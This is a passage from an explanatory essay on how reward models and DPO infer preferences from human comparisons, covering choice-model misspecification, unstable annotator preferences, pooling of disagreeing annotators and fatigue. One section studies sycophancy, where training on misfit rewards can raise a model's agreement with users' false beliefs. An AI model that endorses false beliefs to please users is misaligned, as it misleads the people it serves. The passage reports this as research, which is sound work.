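The proof also depends on equal numbers of comparisons. Take four responses, A, B, C and D, with utilities 5, 4, 2 and 0, and the same annotators. Suppose they compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. A beats D 89% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats D 80% of the time. The fitted rewards are 2.14 for A, 2.83 for B, 1.42 for C and 0 for D, so B ranks above A even though its utility is one unit lower.

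The fit reproduces all three win rates exactly, so the mistake can't be detected from the data. Random clicks keep every win rate below 90%, so one comparison across a large gap can't produce as big a reward difference as two comparisons across smaller gaps. Comparing all six pairs equally often would restore the right order, but typical preference datasets are much closer to the incomplete design.

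Shapira and colleagues construct an example of a different failure that can occur when no set of rewards fits. It concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. Responses a and b agree with a user's false belief, and c and d correct it. The learner draws pairs according to how often the original model produces each response (10%, 50%, 30% and 10% for a to d), so nearly half of the useful comparisons are between b and c. The last column below follows from the rewards that Shapira and colleagues report.

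| Pair | Share of comparisons | First response wins | Fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 15.6% | 49.1% | 42.6% |
| a against c | 9.4% | 41.4% | 39.7% |
| a against d | 3.1% | 12.6% | 50.2% |
| b against c | 46.9% | 35.6% | 47.0% |
| b against d | 15.6% | 98.0% | 57.6% |
| c against d | 9.4% | 5.6% | 60.5% |

The fitted rewards are −0.274 for a, 0.024 for b, 0.145 for c and −0.281 for d. The model predicts that c usually beats d, although in the data d beats c 94% of the time. The model still matches each response's total wins. Response d, for example, wins 42% of its comparisons in both the data and the model.

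Shapira and colleagues then ask whether the annotators favour agreement. Across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, the log-odds of choosing the agreeing one average 0.316. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, the average inferred reward would be higher for agreeing responses by the same amount. Instead, it is 0.066 lower for agreeing responses than for correcting ones, which would suggest that annotators favour correction.

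The preferences in this example form a cycle, in which b usually beats d, d beats c, and c beats b, so there is no true order of utilities to reverse. The fitted order depends on the weights. With equal numbers of comparisons, it would be b, d, c, a instead of c, b, a, d, and agreeing responses would have the higher average reward, by about 0.3. The cycle is also extreme, with log-odds that add up to 7.3, compared with 2.08 for a loop in which each response beats the next one two-thirds of the time. The example proves that the sign can flip but doesn't show that it does for real annotators.

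Shapira and colleagues also prove a limit on how much prediction error can lower the fitted advantage of agreeing responses. If all the true and predicted probabilities for these mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are off by ε on average, the fitted advantage is at least the average log-odds minus ε/[δ(1 − δ)]. When the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, each percentage point of average error can lower the advantage by at most 0.11. In the four-response example, the average error is 17 points and one probability is 98%, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

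### Why average rewards matter

Average rewards determine the direction in which training moves the model. Shapira and colleagues prove that light optimisation makes a model more likely to agree with a false belief if responses that agree with it have a higher average reward than responses that correct it, and less likely if they have a lower one. They tested this prediction by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on prompts where the reward model had given agreeing answers a higher average reward, and fell on the others.

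The choice of link function can change which group of responses has the higher average reward, because it changes the gaps between rewards. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each beat a correcting response 60% of the time, and the other 10%, which are badly written, each win only 2% of the time. Suppose also that all correcting responses are equally good and that annotators compare only agreeing responses with correcting ones. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons. Under the logistic curve, their average reward is 0.02 lower than that of correcting responses, because a 2% win rate implies a very low reward for the badly written ones. Under the probit curve, it is 0.02 higher. Both curves fit the win rates exactly, but light optimisation would reduce agreement under the logistic curve and increase it under the probit curve.

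### When the policy cannot express the reward

So far, the learner could give each response any reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, removes that freedom. It trains the language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

In RLHF, training maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let κ be the weight on the penalty. If the model could adopt any probabilities at all, the best choice would be to multiply each response's original probability by exp(r/κ) and rescale. Solving for the reward gives

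r(y) = κ ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + constant

where π₀ is the original model and π is the trained one. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood in place of r. Each setting of the language model then implies a reward function, and training the model also fits that reward to the labels.

A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't adopt every set of probabilities. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the closest reward the language model can express, as measured by the same weighted divergence as before. In this analysis the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the choice model is right and the misspecification comes from the language model.

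Their example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Any change in θ that makes the first response more likely makes the second, which is the best, less likely. The policy can express only the rewards κθ, −κθ and 0, up to a constant.

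Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. Annotators prefer the first, so the fit raises θ until the expressed reward ranks the first response above the second, and there are too few other comparisons to correct this. If annotators compare the other two pairs equally often, the reversal happens once they compare the first and third responses more than about 3.6 times as often as either other pair. With a ratio of ten and κ = 1, θ is about 0.4. The policy gives the best response 21% of the time instead of 33%, and its expected reward falls from 2 to 1.90.

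Equal numbers of comparisons don't fully solve the problem. The fitted rewards are then −0.43, 0.43 and 0, which puts the best response first but the worst above the middle one. No value of θ gives the right order, because the third response, which is the worst, always lies between the other two. The earlier proof doesn't apply because it requires a learner that can adjust each reward separately.

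RLHF with an accurate reward model would do better even with this restricted policy, because lowering θ increases the expected reward and the optimisation would therefore lower it. Gopalan and colleagues propose a version of DPO that imitates this behaviour by giving each training response an extra adjustable term. These terms absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty limits how much they absorb of the part that should change the policy. In one test they trained Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset and evaluated it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgments. Relative to the original model, ordinary DPO improved accuracy by 14% and the new version by 32%. These gains are consistent with the theory, but they don't show how often ordinary DPO reverses preferences in a large network.

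A different problem can arise even when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when the optimal RLHF policy is still more likely to produce the worse of two responses. Suppose the original model is 20 times as likely to produce the worse response, the better one has a reward advantage of 1, and κ is 0.5. The optimal RLHF policy multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(2), or about 7.4, so it still produces the worse one about 2.7 times as often.

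That conclusion seems too strong for an unrestricted policy with many labels on each pair. DPO raises the log-odds by the same 2 units to match the annotators' win rate, so it reaches the same policy. The methods can differ when a pair has only one label, because DPO can then keep increasing the log-odds without limit. A policy that still prefers the worse response isn't evidence that the reward is wrong, since the penalty alone can cause this.

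### Earlier results from demonstrations

Most of the earlier theory is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward from a person's actions. Those actions affect what happens later, so the learner needs a model of how far ahead the person looks and what they expect to happen. An annotator who compares two finished responses makes a simpler choice.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with known biases, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and overestimating their control over events. In one set of simulations, with 20 small random environments and 64 candidate reward functions, they scored a learner on the probability it gave to the true reward function. When the learner treated a biased demonstrator as rational but noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior beliefs.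 A learner that assumed the right type of bias but not its exact strength did better than one that used the noisy-rational model.

They also found that a biased demonstrator could reveal more than a perfectly rational one if the learner knew the bias. In their driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they care about speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake. Errors are informative in comparisons too. An annotator who always chose the better response would reveal the order of utilities but not the size of the gaps between them. The gaps can only be inferred from how often annotators choose the worse response, so the estimates depend heavily on the assumed choice curve.

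Simulations can't show how large the error in the inferred reward could be in general. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first give a negative result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any dataset of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared distance between them is more than half the largest possible value.

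The construction alters the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. Because the actions are continuous, a narrow spike in probability at each of them hardly changes the overall behaviour but greatly changes how likely the data are. Hong and colleagues consider this too contrived to be likely in practice. An annotator choosing between two responses can't behave this way, because there are only two probabilities to alter.

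Hong and colleagues' positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action, under both the true and the assumed model, is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the two models. Hong and colleagues also report that several simulated biases, and one they derived from human demonstrations, behaved as this result predicts.

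For a single comparison under the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature is σ(d)·[1 − σ(d)], where d is the reward gap. It is 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, so a guarantee that covers gaps of up to 4 is 11 times looser than one that covers gaps of up to 1. When a choice is nearly certain, a small error in its probability can change the inferred gap a lot.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked instead whether the learned reward leads to the same decisions as the true one, assuming unlimited data. If the two rewards only need to have the same optimal policies, the softmax model works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, the demonstrator must follow the softmax model, though the assumed β can be wrong. The example of the safe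 answer and the risky attempt shows the same difference for comparisons.

The softmax model still tolerated more misspecification than the assumption that people always act optimally, which tolerated none. But under all the standard models, a wrong assumption about how much the demonstrator discounts the future, or about how actions affect the environment, could change even which policies are optimal under the inferred reward. The findings about discounting and the environment have no direct counterpart when annotators compare finished responses.

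The tolerance result also needs a further condition before it applies to comparisons. Skalse and Abate require that some reward function explains the observed behaviour perfectly under the assumed model. The softmax model meets this requirement for demonstrators who take every action with positive probability, because suitable values can reproduce any such probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce every set of pairwise win rates, and no rewards fit those in the four-response example.

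### How the measure of error changes the verdict

The 2023 analysis treated two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it couldn't distinguish a trivial error from a serious one. In a second study, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measured the distance between rewards and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. This doesn't contradict the linear bound that Hong and colleagues proved, because the two studies measure error differently.

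Skalse and Abate object that the distance between reward parameters can be misleading. Multiplying every reward by ten produces a large distance, although the ranking of policies stays the same. Rewards of 0.01 and 0 for two responses are very close to rewards of 0 and 0.01, but they rank the responses in opposite orders. Their measure first removes the differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, then scales each reward function to the same size. For a single choice among responses, this means subtracting the average reward and dividing by the length of the resulting vector. Half the distance between the two results is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

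A single pair of responses shows how both studies can be right. Suppose A is better than B by 0.02 units and β = 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A wins 50.5% of the time. A slight bias against A reduces this to 49.5%, and the learner infers a gap of −0.02. The divergence between the two probabilities (0.0002) and the squared error in the gap (0.0016) are both tiny, and the squared error satisfies the linear bound. But on the measure used by Skalse and Abate, the error is 1, the largest possible, because the learned reward is higher for the worse response.

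Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate say this is false in most real cases, and they criticise the concavity assumption as opaque and mostly unexamined.

Neither measure shows how much the error in the two-response example would matter to the annotators. Because labels reveal only β times utility, the same 50.5% win rate means that A is better by 0.02 units if β is 1 and by 2 units if β is 0.01.

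## When there is no single stable utility

Measuring how far a fitted reward is from the true utility assumes that a true utility exists. Under the softmax rule, an annotator's choices can vary, but only because of noise around fixed values. Survey researchers and psychologists have long described people who have no values for the options they are asked about, or whose values depend on the wording of the question.

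*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to RLHF. It starts with the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave essentially random answers to the same political question when asked again months later. Such answers are called non-attitudes, because the person has no opinion but replies anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The psychologist Paul Slovic described constructed preferences, which are judgments that people form on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than when they read about a "10% mortality rate".

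When an annotator has a non-attitude, there is no utility gap for the learner to find. If the answers are random, the fitted gap will be close to zero, which is a reasonable result for a person who doesn't care. If the answers follow a cue, such as which response came first, the fit attributes the cue's effect to reward. A constructed preference does involve a utility gap, but that gap may exist only in the context that produced it.

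### Similar prompts, different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two existing datasets: PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms, where they scored how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. The researchers searched for pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. In a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, the rate was 54.9%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are included.

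These rates are weak evidence of unstable utilities. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If the shifts were normally distributed around zero, 32% of them would exceed one standard deviation even if every utility were fixed.

Some of the differences may also be justified. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the person may have thought one response was better. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, which 100 people rated. Three pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four, the researchers expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful, and in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations, people did so by more than 15 points.

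A stricter count leaves 78 of the 673 observations (11.6%). In 47 of these, ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. In the other 31, the person rated the milder prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The two prompts' average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7, so many people rated the first one higher. Either the wording affected their judgment, or the prompts were less equivalent than the single researcher who classified them thought.

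### Four types of response

For a cleaner test, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM cases in which one person rated the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points and sorted them into four types.

| Type | What the rating reflects | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No underlying preference | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
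| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | A failure of the task, such as careless reading | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, here one that had not settled | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

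They recommend that developers exclude or downweight non-attitudes, collect constructed preferences more carefully, fix the task that produces artefacts, and train on genuine preferences.

The examples show that some people's ratings of identical material vary a great deal. But the percentages don't show how common each type is among annotations in general, as the researchers acknowledge, because they selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency. They also sorted the cases partly by whether they could imagine a reason to care about the content. They could imagine none for greetings and thanks, so they classed all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes, although careless clicks could have produced the same scores.

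Ratings can also change when choices don't. Suppose a person scores two responses 80 and 60 one day, and 60 and 40 the next. Both scores fell by 20 points, which counts as inconsistent, but the person prefers the same response both days, so the change would not affect a reward model that learns from comparisons.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these inconsistencies are not just inattention, because they persist among people who pass attention checks, and because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explain almost none of the variation between annotators. They accept part of the case for random utility, agreeing that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A and that training on that preference can be defensible. But they object that the same model also covers people who have no preference, and people who respond to wording or order that a system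 shouldn't learn from.

### Whether inconsistency changes harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' inconsistency does not average out over many labels, as it would if it were only noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

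The 13-point difference is the gap between the two halves, although their abstract describes it as the effect of removing annotators. If the halves contributed equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. Removing any group of annotators also flips some close majorities, so the 18.6% has to be compared with the result of removing the same number at random.

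The measure behind these results is the variance of a person's ratings across different prompts on the same theme, relative to a baseline for that person, so it is not a retest either. An annotator who rates every prompt about self-harm as extremely harmful counts as more consistent than one who distinguishes a request for prevention advice from a request for instructions. The lower ratings in the less consistent half may therefore come partly from people who make finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

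### What a retest can show

Asking people to repeat a comparison gives more direct evidence about choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared two responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one response used personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 51 (68%).

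Agreement was 73.9% when the person had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. A softmax model predicts a difference in this direction, because a larger utility gap makes choices more consistent. But the two groups had only 46 and 29 pairs, so the difference is about 1.4 standard errors. The 95% interval for the overall rate is roughly 57% to 79%, even if all 75 judgments were independent. Participants could also call the responses about the same, so some of the 24 mismatches may be ties instead of reversals.

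Taken at face value, 68% is compatible with perfectly stable utilities. If a person picks the better response 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, they will agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Other accounts give the same figure:

- The person has a firm preference on 36% of pairs and answers at random on the other 64%, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5.
- The person never makes an error, but changes their mind on 32% of pairs between the two sessions.

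On the softmax account, a learner can use all the labels as they are. If the person answers at random on most pairs, the labels on those pairs carry no information about values. If the person changes their mind between sessions, the learner has to choose which session's labels to use.

A third session would not separate the softmax chooser from the person who often answers at random, because each would give the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs. Four sessions would separate them, because the softmax chooser would give each answer twice on 15% of pairs and the other person on 24%. To detect changes of mind, an experimenter could vary the delay between sessions. Independent noise gives the same agreement after ten minutes as after three days, while real changes accumulate and lower agreement at the longer delay. But people may remember their answers after ten minutes, which would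 also raise agreement at the short delay.

This limits the diagnostic that Ghafouri and colleagues propose. They expect a person with a real preference to repeat an answer almost every time, and treat agreement near 50% as a sign of a non-attitude. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who sees a utility gap of 1 between two responses, with β = 1, repeats their choice only 61% of the time. A person who finds the responses equally good repeats it 50% of the time, even if they have a definite view of each.

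Other evidence suggests that people's judgments can be quite stable. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight annotators to rate how similar two chatbot responses were overall, in form and in meaning, each on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time, in reversed order and at least 12 items later. Of the 24 repeated ratings on each scale, 16 were identical for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and none differed by more than one point.

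Qiu and colleagues reasonably call this high stability, but it conflicts less with the PRISM results than it seems to. One step on a five-point scale is a quarter of its range, equivalent to 25 points out of 100. A third of the overall ratings moved that far, although on such a coarse scale a small change of opinion can shift a rating by a whole step if it was near a boundary. Consistent answers were also easier to give in this task, because participants judged similarity instead of preference and saw the repeats in the same round.

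Different annotators agreed with one another much less. Their agreement on similarity of meaning was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Each person may therefore have applied a fairly stable standard that differed from other people's.

### One instruction, several criteria

Part of the difference between annotators comes from instructions that leave them to decide what "better" means. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion". In their example, a user says they are tired and have trouble concentrating. A good response should be accurate, refer the user to an expert, and avoid causing anxiety. No response does all three equally well, so an annotator's choice depends on how they rank these principles.

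Suppose response A scores 3 for accuracy and 0 for reassurance, while B scores 1 and 3. An annotator who gives accuracy 70% of the weight values A at 2.1 and B at 1.6. An annotator who weights the two criteria equally values A at 1.5 and B at 2.0. With β = 1, the first annotator picks A 62% of the time and the second picks it 38% of the time. If half the labels come from each, A wins half its comparisons and the fitted reward gap is zero, which is wrong under either weighting. A single annotator could produce the same result if the developer rewrote the guidelines halfway through data collection.

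Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also weigh conflicting principles. But legal systems expect judges to be open about their reasoning, and precedents develop slowly enough for other courts to review them. A preference label records no reasons, and a model trained on it can apply the annotator's judgment in millions of conversations. From two datasets of safety preferences, Buyl and colleagues conclude that annotators have too much discretion and often use it arbitrarily. The finding of arbitrariness depends on the list of principles used, because an annotator who goes against every principle on the list may be following one that is missing.

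A retest cannot detect that annotators interpret a criterion differently, because each annotator can still be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their labels then reflect genuine preferences about two different questions, and the average does not measure either preference.

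### People who know they are training an AI

The purpose of a task can change people's choices even when the options stay the same. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a person who cares only about money should accept any positive amount.

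According to WashU, the researchers' university, participants who were told that their decisions would teach an AI to play the game were consistently more likely to seek a fair share, even when it cost them a few dollars. The change persisted after the researchers told them that their choices no longer trained the AI. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, also examined whether people still do this when they will not benefit from the training.

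Suppose a person accepts a low offer 80% of the time in ordinary play and 60% of the time when training an AI. At β = 1, a learner would infer that accepting is better by 1.39 units from the ordinary choices and by 0.41 units from the training choices. Both estimates may be correct, because the ordinary choices reflect what the person wants for themselves in the game, while the training choices partly reflect how they want an AI to behave.

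A developer may well want the second kind of judgment. Problems arise when the developer combines it with other data, such as votes from users who only want a useful answer, or assumes that a reward learned from paid annotators measures what those same people would enjoy as users. The size of the effect in RLHF is uncertain. Players in the ultimatum game gave up money to influence the AI, whereas an annotator usually gives up nothing by favouring the fairer of two responses, so the effect could be stronger in annotation. It could also be weaker, because most comparisons don't raise questions of fairness.

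### Pooling people who disagree

Even if every annotator has stable utilities and follows the softmax rule exactly, the group as a whole generally does not. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B by 1 unit and the other 30% prefer B by 10, with β = 1 for everyone. The probability that a randomly drawn annotator picks A is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−10) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.512

The log-odds are about 0.05, so the fitted reward is slightly higher for A. But average utility is 2.3 units higher for B, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3.

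The reversal happens because the logistic curve flattens. The people who prefer B already choose it almost every time, so a stronger preference cannot show up in their labels. If they preferred B by 1,000 units, the fitted gap would still be 0.05 in favour of A.

The fit reproduces the win rate for this one pair exactly, so, as with the earlier mixture of careful and random annotators, it takes a chain of comparisons to show that the combined group isn't a softmax chooser. If the first group also prefers B to C by 1 unit and the second prefers C to B by 10, A beats C 62% of the time, whereas adding the log-odds for A over B and B over C gives 52%.

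The same arithmetic can apply within one person. The political scientist John Zaller, whom Ghafouri and colleagues cite, argues that people hold many considerations on a topic and answer from whichever are salient at the time. A person who judges a response as "balanced" on 70% of occasions and "evasive" on 30% behaves like a population with two types of annotator. This person's choices would still follow a softmax overall if the variation came from independent Gumbel shocks, but switching between two sharply different frames generally doesn't produce a softmax.

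The claim that the pooled fit gets the example wrong depends on comparing utilities between people, but we can infer only β times utility from their choices. The 30% who almost always choose B may feel ten times as strongly as the others, or they may feel equally strongly and have a β of 10. In the second case, average utility favours A by 0.4, and the pooled fit ranks the options correctly. A developer who wants to maximise average utility therefore needs other evidence of how strongly people feel, or has to assume that everyone's noise has the same scale.

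### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, make that assumption and ask how to recover average utility from pooled labels. In their model, each annotator has a list of weights on features of a response, such as accuracy or length, and the utility of a response is the weighted sum of its features. If the feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed, the standard fit produces weights proportional to an average of the annotators' weights. Each annotator counts in that average in proportion to their mean value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they choose the first response. This quantity is 0.25 when they are equally likely to choose either response and approaches zero as their choice becomes certain, so the fit counts people with strong preferences less.

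Under the assumption of normal features made by Aouad and colleagues, the most confident people still have some influence in the limit, although the paper concludes that they are ignored altogether. Stronger preferences lower the factor p(1 − p), but they also increase the weights it multiplies, and the product approaches a positive upper limit. This cap on influence is enough to distort the result. For example, if one annotator has a typical utility gap of 1 and another with the same tastes has a typical gap of 10, the second has about 1.9 times as much influence on the fit, while a true average would give them 10 times as much.

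No correction works for every population, as Aouad and colleagues note from earlier work. They therefore assume that people's utilities are symmetric around the average, so a given departure from the average gap (A's utility minus B's) is as common as the opposite departure. Let t be the average gap and e an individual's departure from it. A's share of choices is the average of σ(t + e) over the population. If t is zero, symmetry makes this share one half. The share rises with t, so people choose A more than half the time exactly when its average utility is higher than B's.

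The majority therefore ranks each pair correctly. The sign estimator uses this by choosing the reward function whose rankings agree with as many labels as possible. Standard maximum likelihood also fits how often each response wins. When the reward model can't fit every pair, maximum likelihood may get the order wrong on some pairs in order to fit the win rates on others more closely. Aouad and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can remain biased even in a symmetric population.

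The 70/30 example does not satisfy the assumption, because some annotators depart from the average gap by 3.3 units in one direction and the rest by 7.7 in the other. A wins 51.2% of the comparisons, so the sign estimator would favour A too. The method protects against errors in combining pairs, but it can't recover a minority's stronger preference when most votes go the other way.

Another difficulty appears in a symmetric version of the example, where half the annotators prefer A by 5.4 units and half prefer B by 10. Average utility again favours B by 2.3 units, and B does win the majority, but with only 50.2% of the choices. The lead would reach two standard errors only after about 200,000 labels on this pair. A reward model can pool information from similar pairs, but those pairs may have equally narrow majorities.

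Economists commonly assume that tastes are distributed symmetrically, and their most widely used models of differences between people use a normal distribution. This assumption is less obviously reasonable for annotators. If most people mildly prefer a blunt answer and a few find it deeply upsetting, the distribution has a long tail on one side. Average utility and majority opinion are also most likely to conflict in such cases.

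With linear utilities and some further conditions, the sign estimator's error shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of labels, up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the error takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times for a typical well-specified fit. Finding the exact optimum is also computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues replace the count of agreements with a smooth curve and gradually sharpen it during training.

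Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each built from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over another, across 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted utilities to these probabilities, treated the fitted utilities as the truth, and generated new labels from them. With 200,000 labels, the angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63° under the standard fit to 41° under the sign estimator. Disagreement with the average preference fell from about 13% of pairs to under 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts people into groups and fits a separate reward for each, even though that method used information about who gave which label.

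The simulated population was not exactly symmetric, so the gains do not depend entirely on the symmetry assumption. But every simulated person had fixed utilities and chose by the softmax rule with the same β. The experiment therefore tests how to combine the preferences of people who disagree with one another, but it includes no one whose own preferences change with the wording of a prompt or the purpose of the task.

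## When errors are not independent: fatigue, position and shared bias

Even annotators with stable utilities make errors, and the softmax rule treats these errors as independent. A tired annotator who has stopped reading breaks this assumption, because they will keep making mistakes. So do annotators who favour whichever response appears first, and groups of annotators who all like long or agreeable answers. These errors distort the fitted reward in different ways, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not correct them.

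### Careless labels shrink large gaps most

Suppose annotators click at random on a share ε of comparisons and follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 on the rest. If A is better than B by d units, they choose A with probability

P(A) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)·σ(d)

Maximum likelihood sets the fitted gap to the log-odds of the probability that annotators choose A. With 10% random clicks and a true gap of 4, annotators choose A 93.4% of the time instead of 98.2%, and the fitted gap is 2.65. For a true gap of 1, the fitted gap is 0.89. The fitted gaps keep the same order, but the larger is about three times the smaller instead of four.

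| Random clicks | Fitted gap when the true gap is 1 | True gap 2 | True gap 4 | Largest possible fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | no limit |
| 10% | 0.89 | 1.68 | 2.65 | 2.94 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 1.19 | 1.64 | 1.73 |

The limit in the last column exists because half of the random clicks go to the worse response, however bad it is.

It is hard to say which row is realistic. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. If this means 20% of labels favoured the worse response, and careless clicking caused all of those errors, 40% of clicks would be random. The true share is probably much lower, because careful annotators also make mistakes on close pairs and, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, some inconsistency comes from people with no settled preference.

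A fixed error rate is a different assumption from a fixed share of random clicks. In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) mention earlier simulations in which annotators got 10% of comparisons wrong however far apart the two texts were. Every pair then has a win rate of 90%, so fitting any single pair gives a gap of 2.20, whatever the true gap is. Haak and Schaer instead let accuracy rise with the gap and level off at 99%.

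Fatigue makes ε grow during a session. Suppose it rises steadily from 0 to 30%. If each annotator sees the pairs in a different random order, every pair gets the same mix of early and late labels. The result is the same as with a constant 15%, because P(A) is linear in ε. If everyone sees the pairs in the same order, the fitted gaps shrink more for later pairs, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than C by 2 units and B is better than C by 1.5. If annotators compare B with C at the start of the session and A with C at the end, the fitted gaps are 1.5 and 1.19, so B ranks above A.

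Tired annotators might also read every pair but less carefully, which would lower β. Halving β turns gaps of 4 and 1 into 2 and 0.5, so their ratio stays the same. Researchers can use very easy pairs to distinguish the two kinds of fatigue. If A is better by 10 units, an annotator with β = 0.5 chooses B less than 1% of the time, while one who clicks at random on 10% of pairs chooses B 5% of the time.

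### How labelling changes over a session

Annotators generally speed up as they work. In *Crowdsourcing image analysis for plant phenomics to generate ground truth data*, the time people spent on each image fell by about 1% with every question. In *Assessing the difficulty of annotating medical data in crowdworking*, people became about 0.7 seconds faster with each item. They may have been taking less care or getting better at the task, and studies that also measured quality have conflicting results.

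The largest decline comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Their median time per label fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Two of them also gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which suggests that they were no longer considering each tweet.

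Speed doesn't seem to explain the fall in agreement. The biggest speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and the biggest drop came after the pace had levelled off. Agreement depended more on how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. It was 0.98 when they all labelled it within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework made the students spread the later batches over more days.

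Another possibility is that students who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other were sitting together and discussing it, although the software hid each student's labels from the others. The high agreement in the early batches would then partly reflect shared judgments, and those labels might be no more accurate than the later ones.

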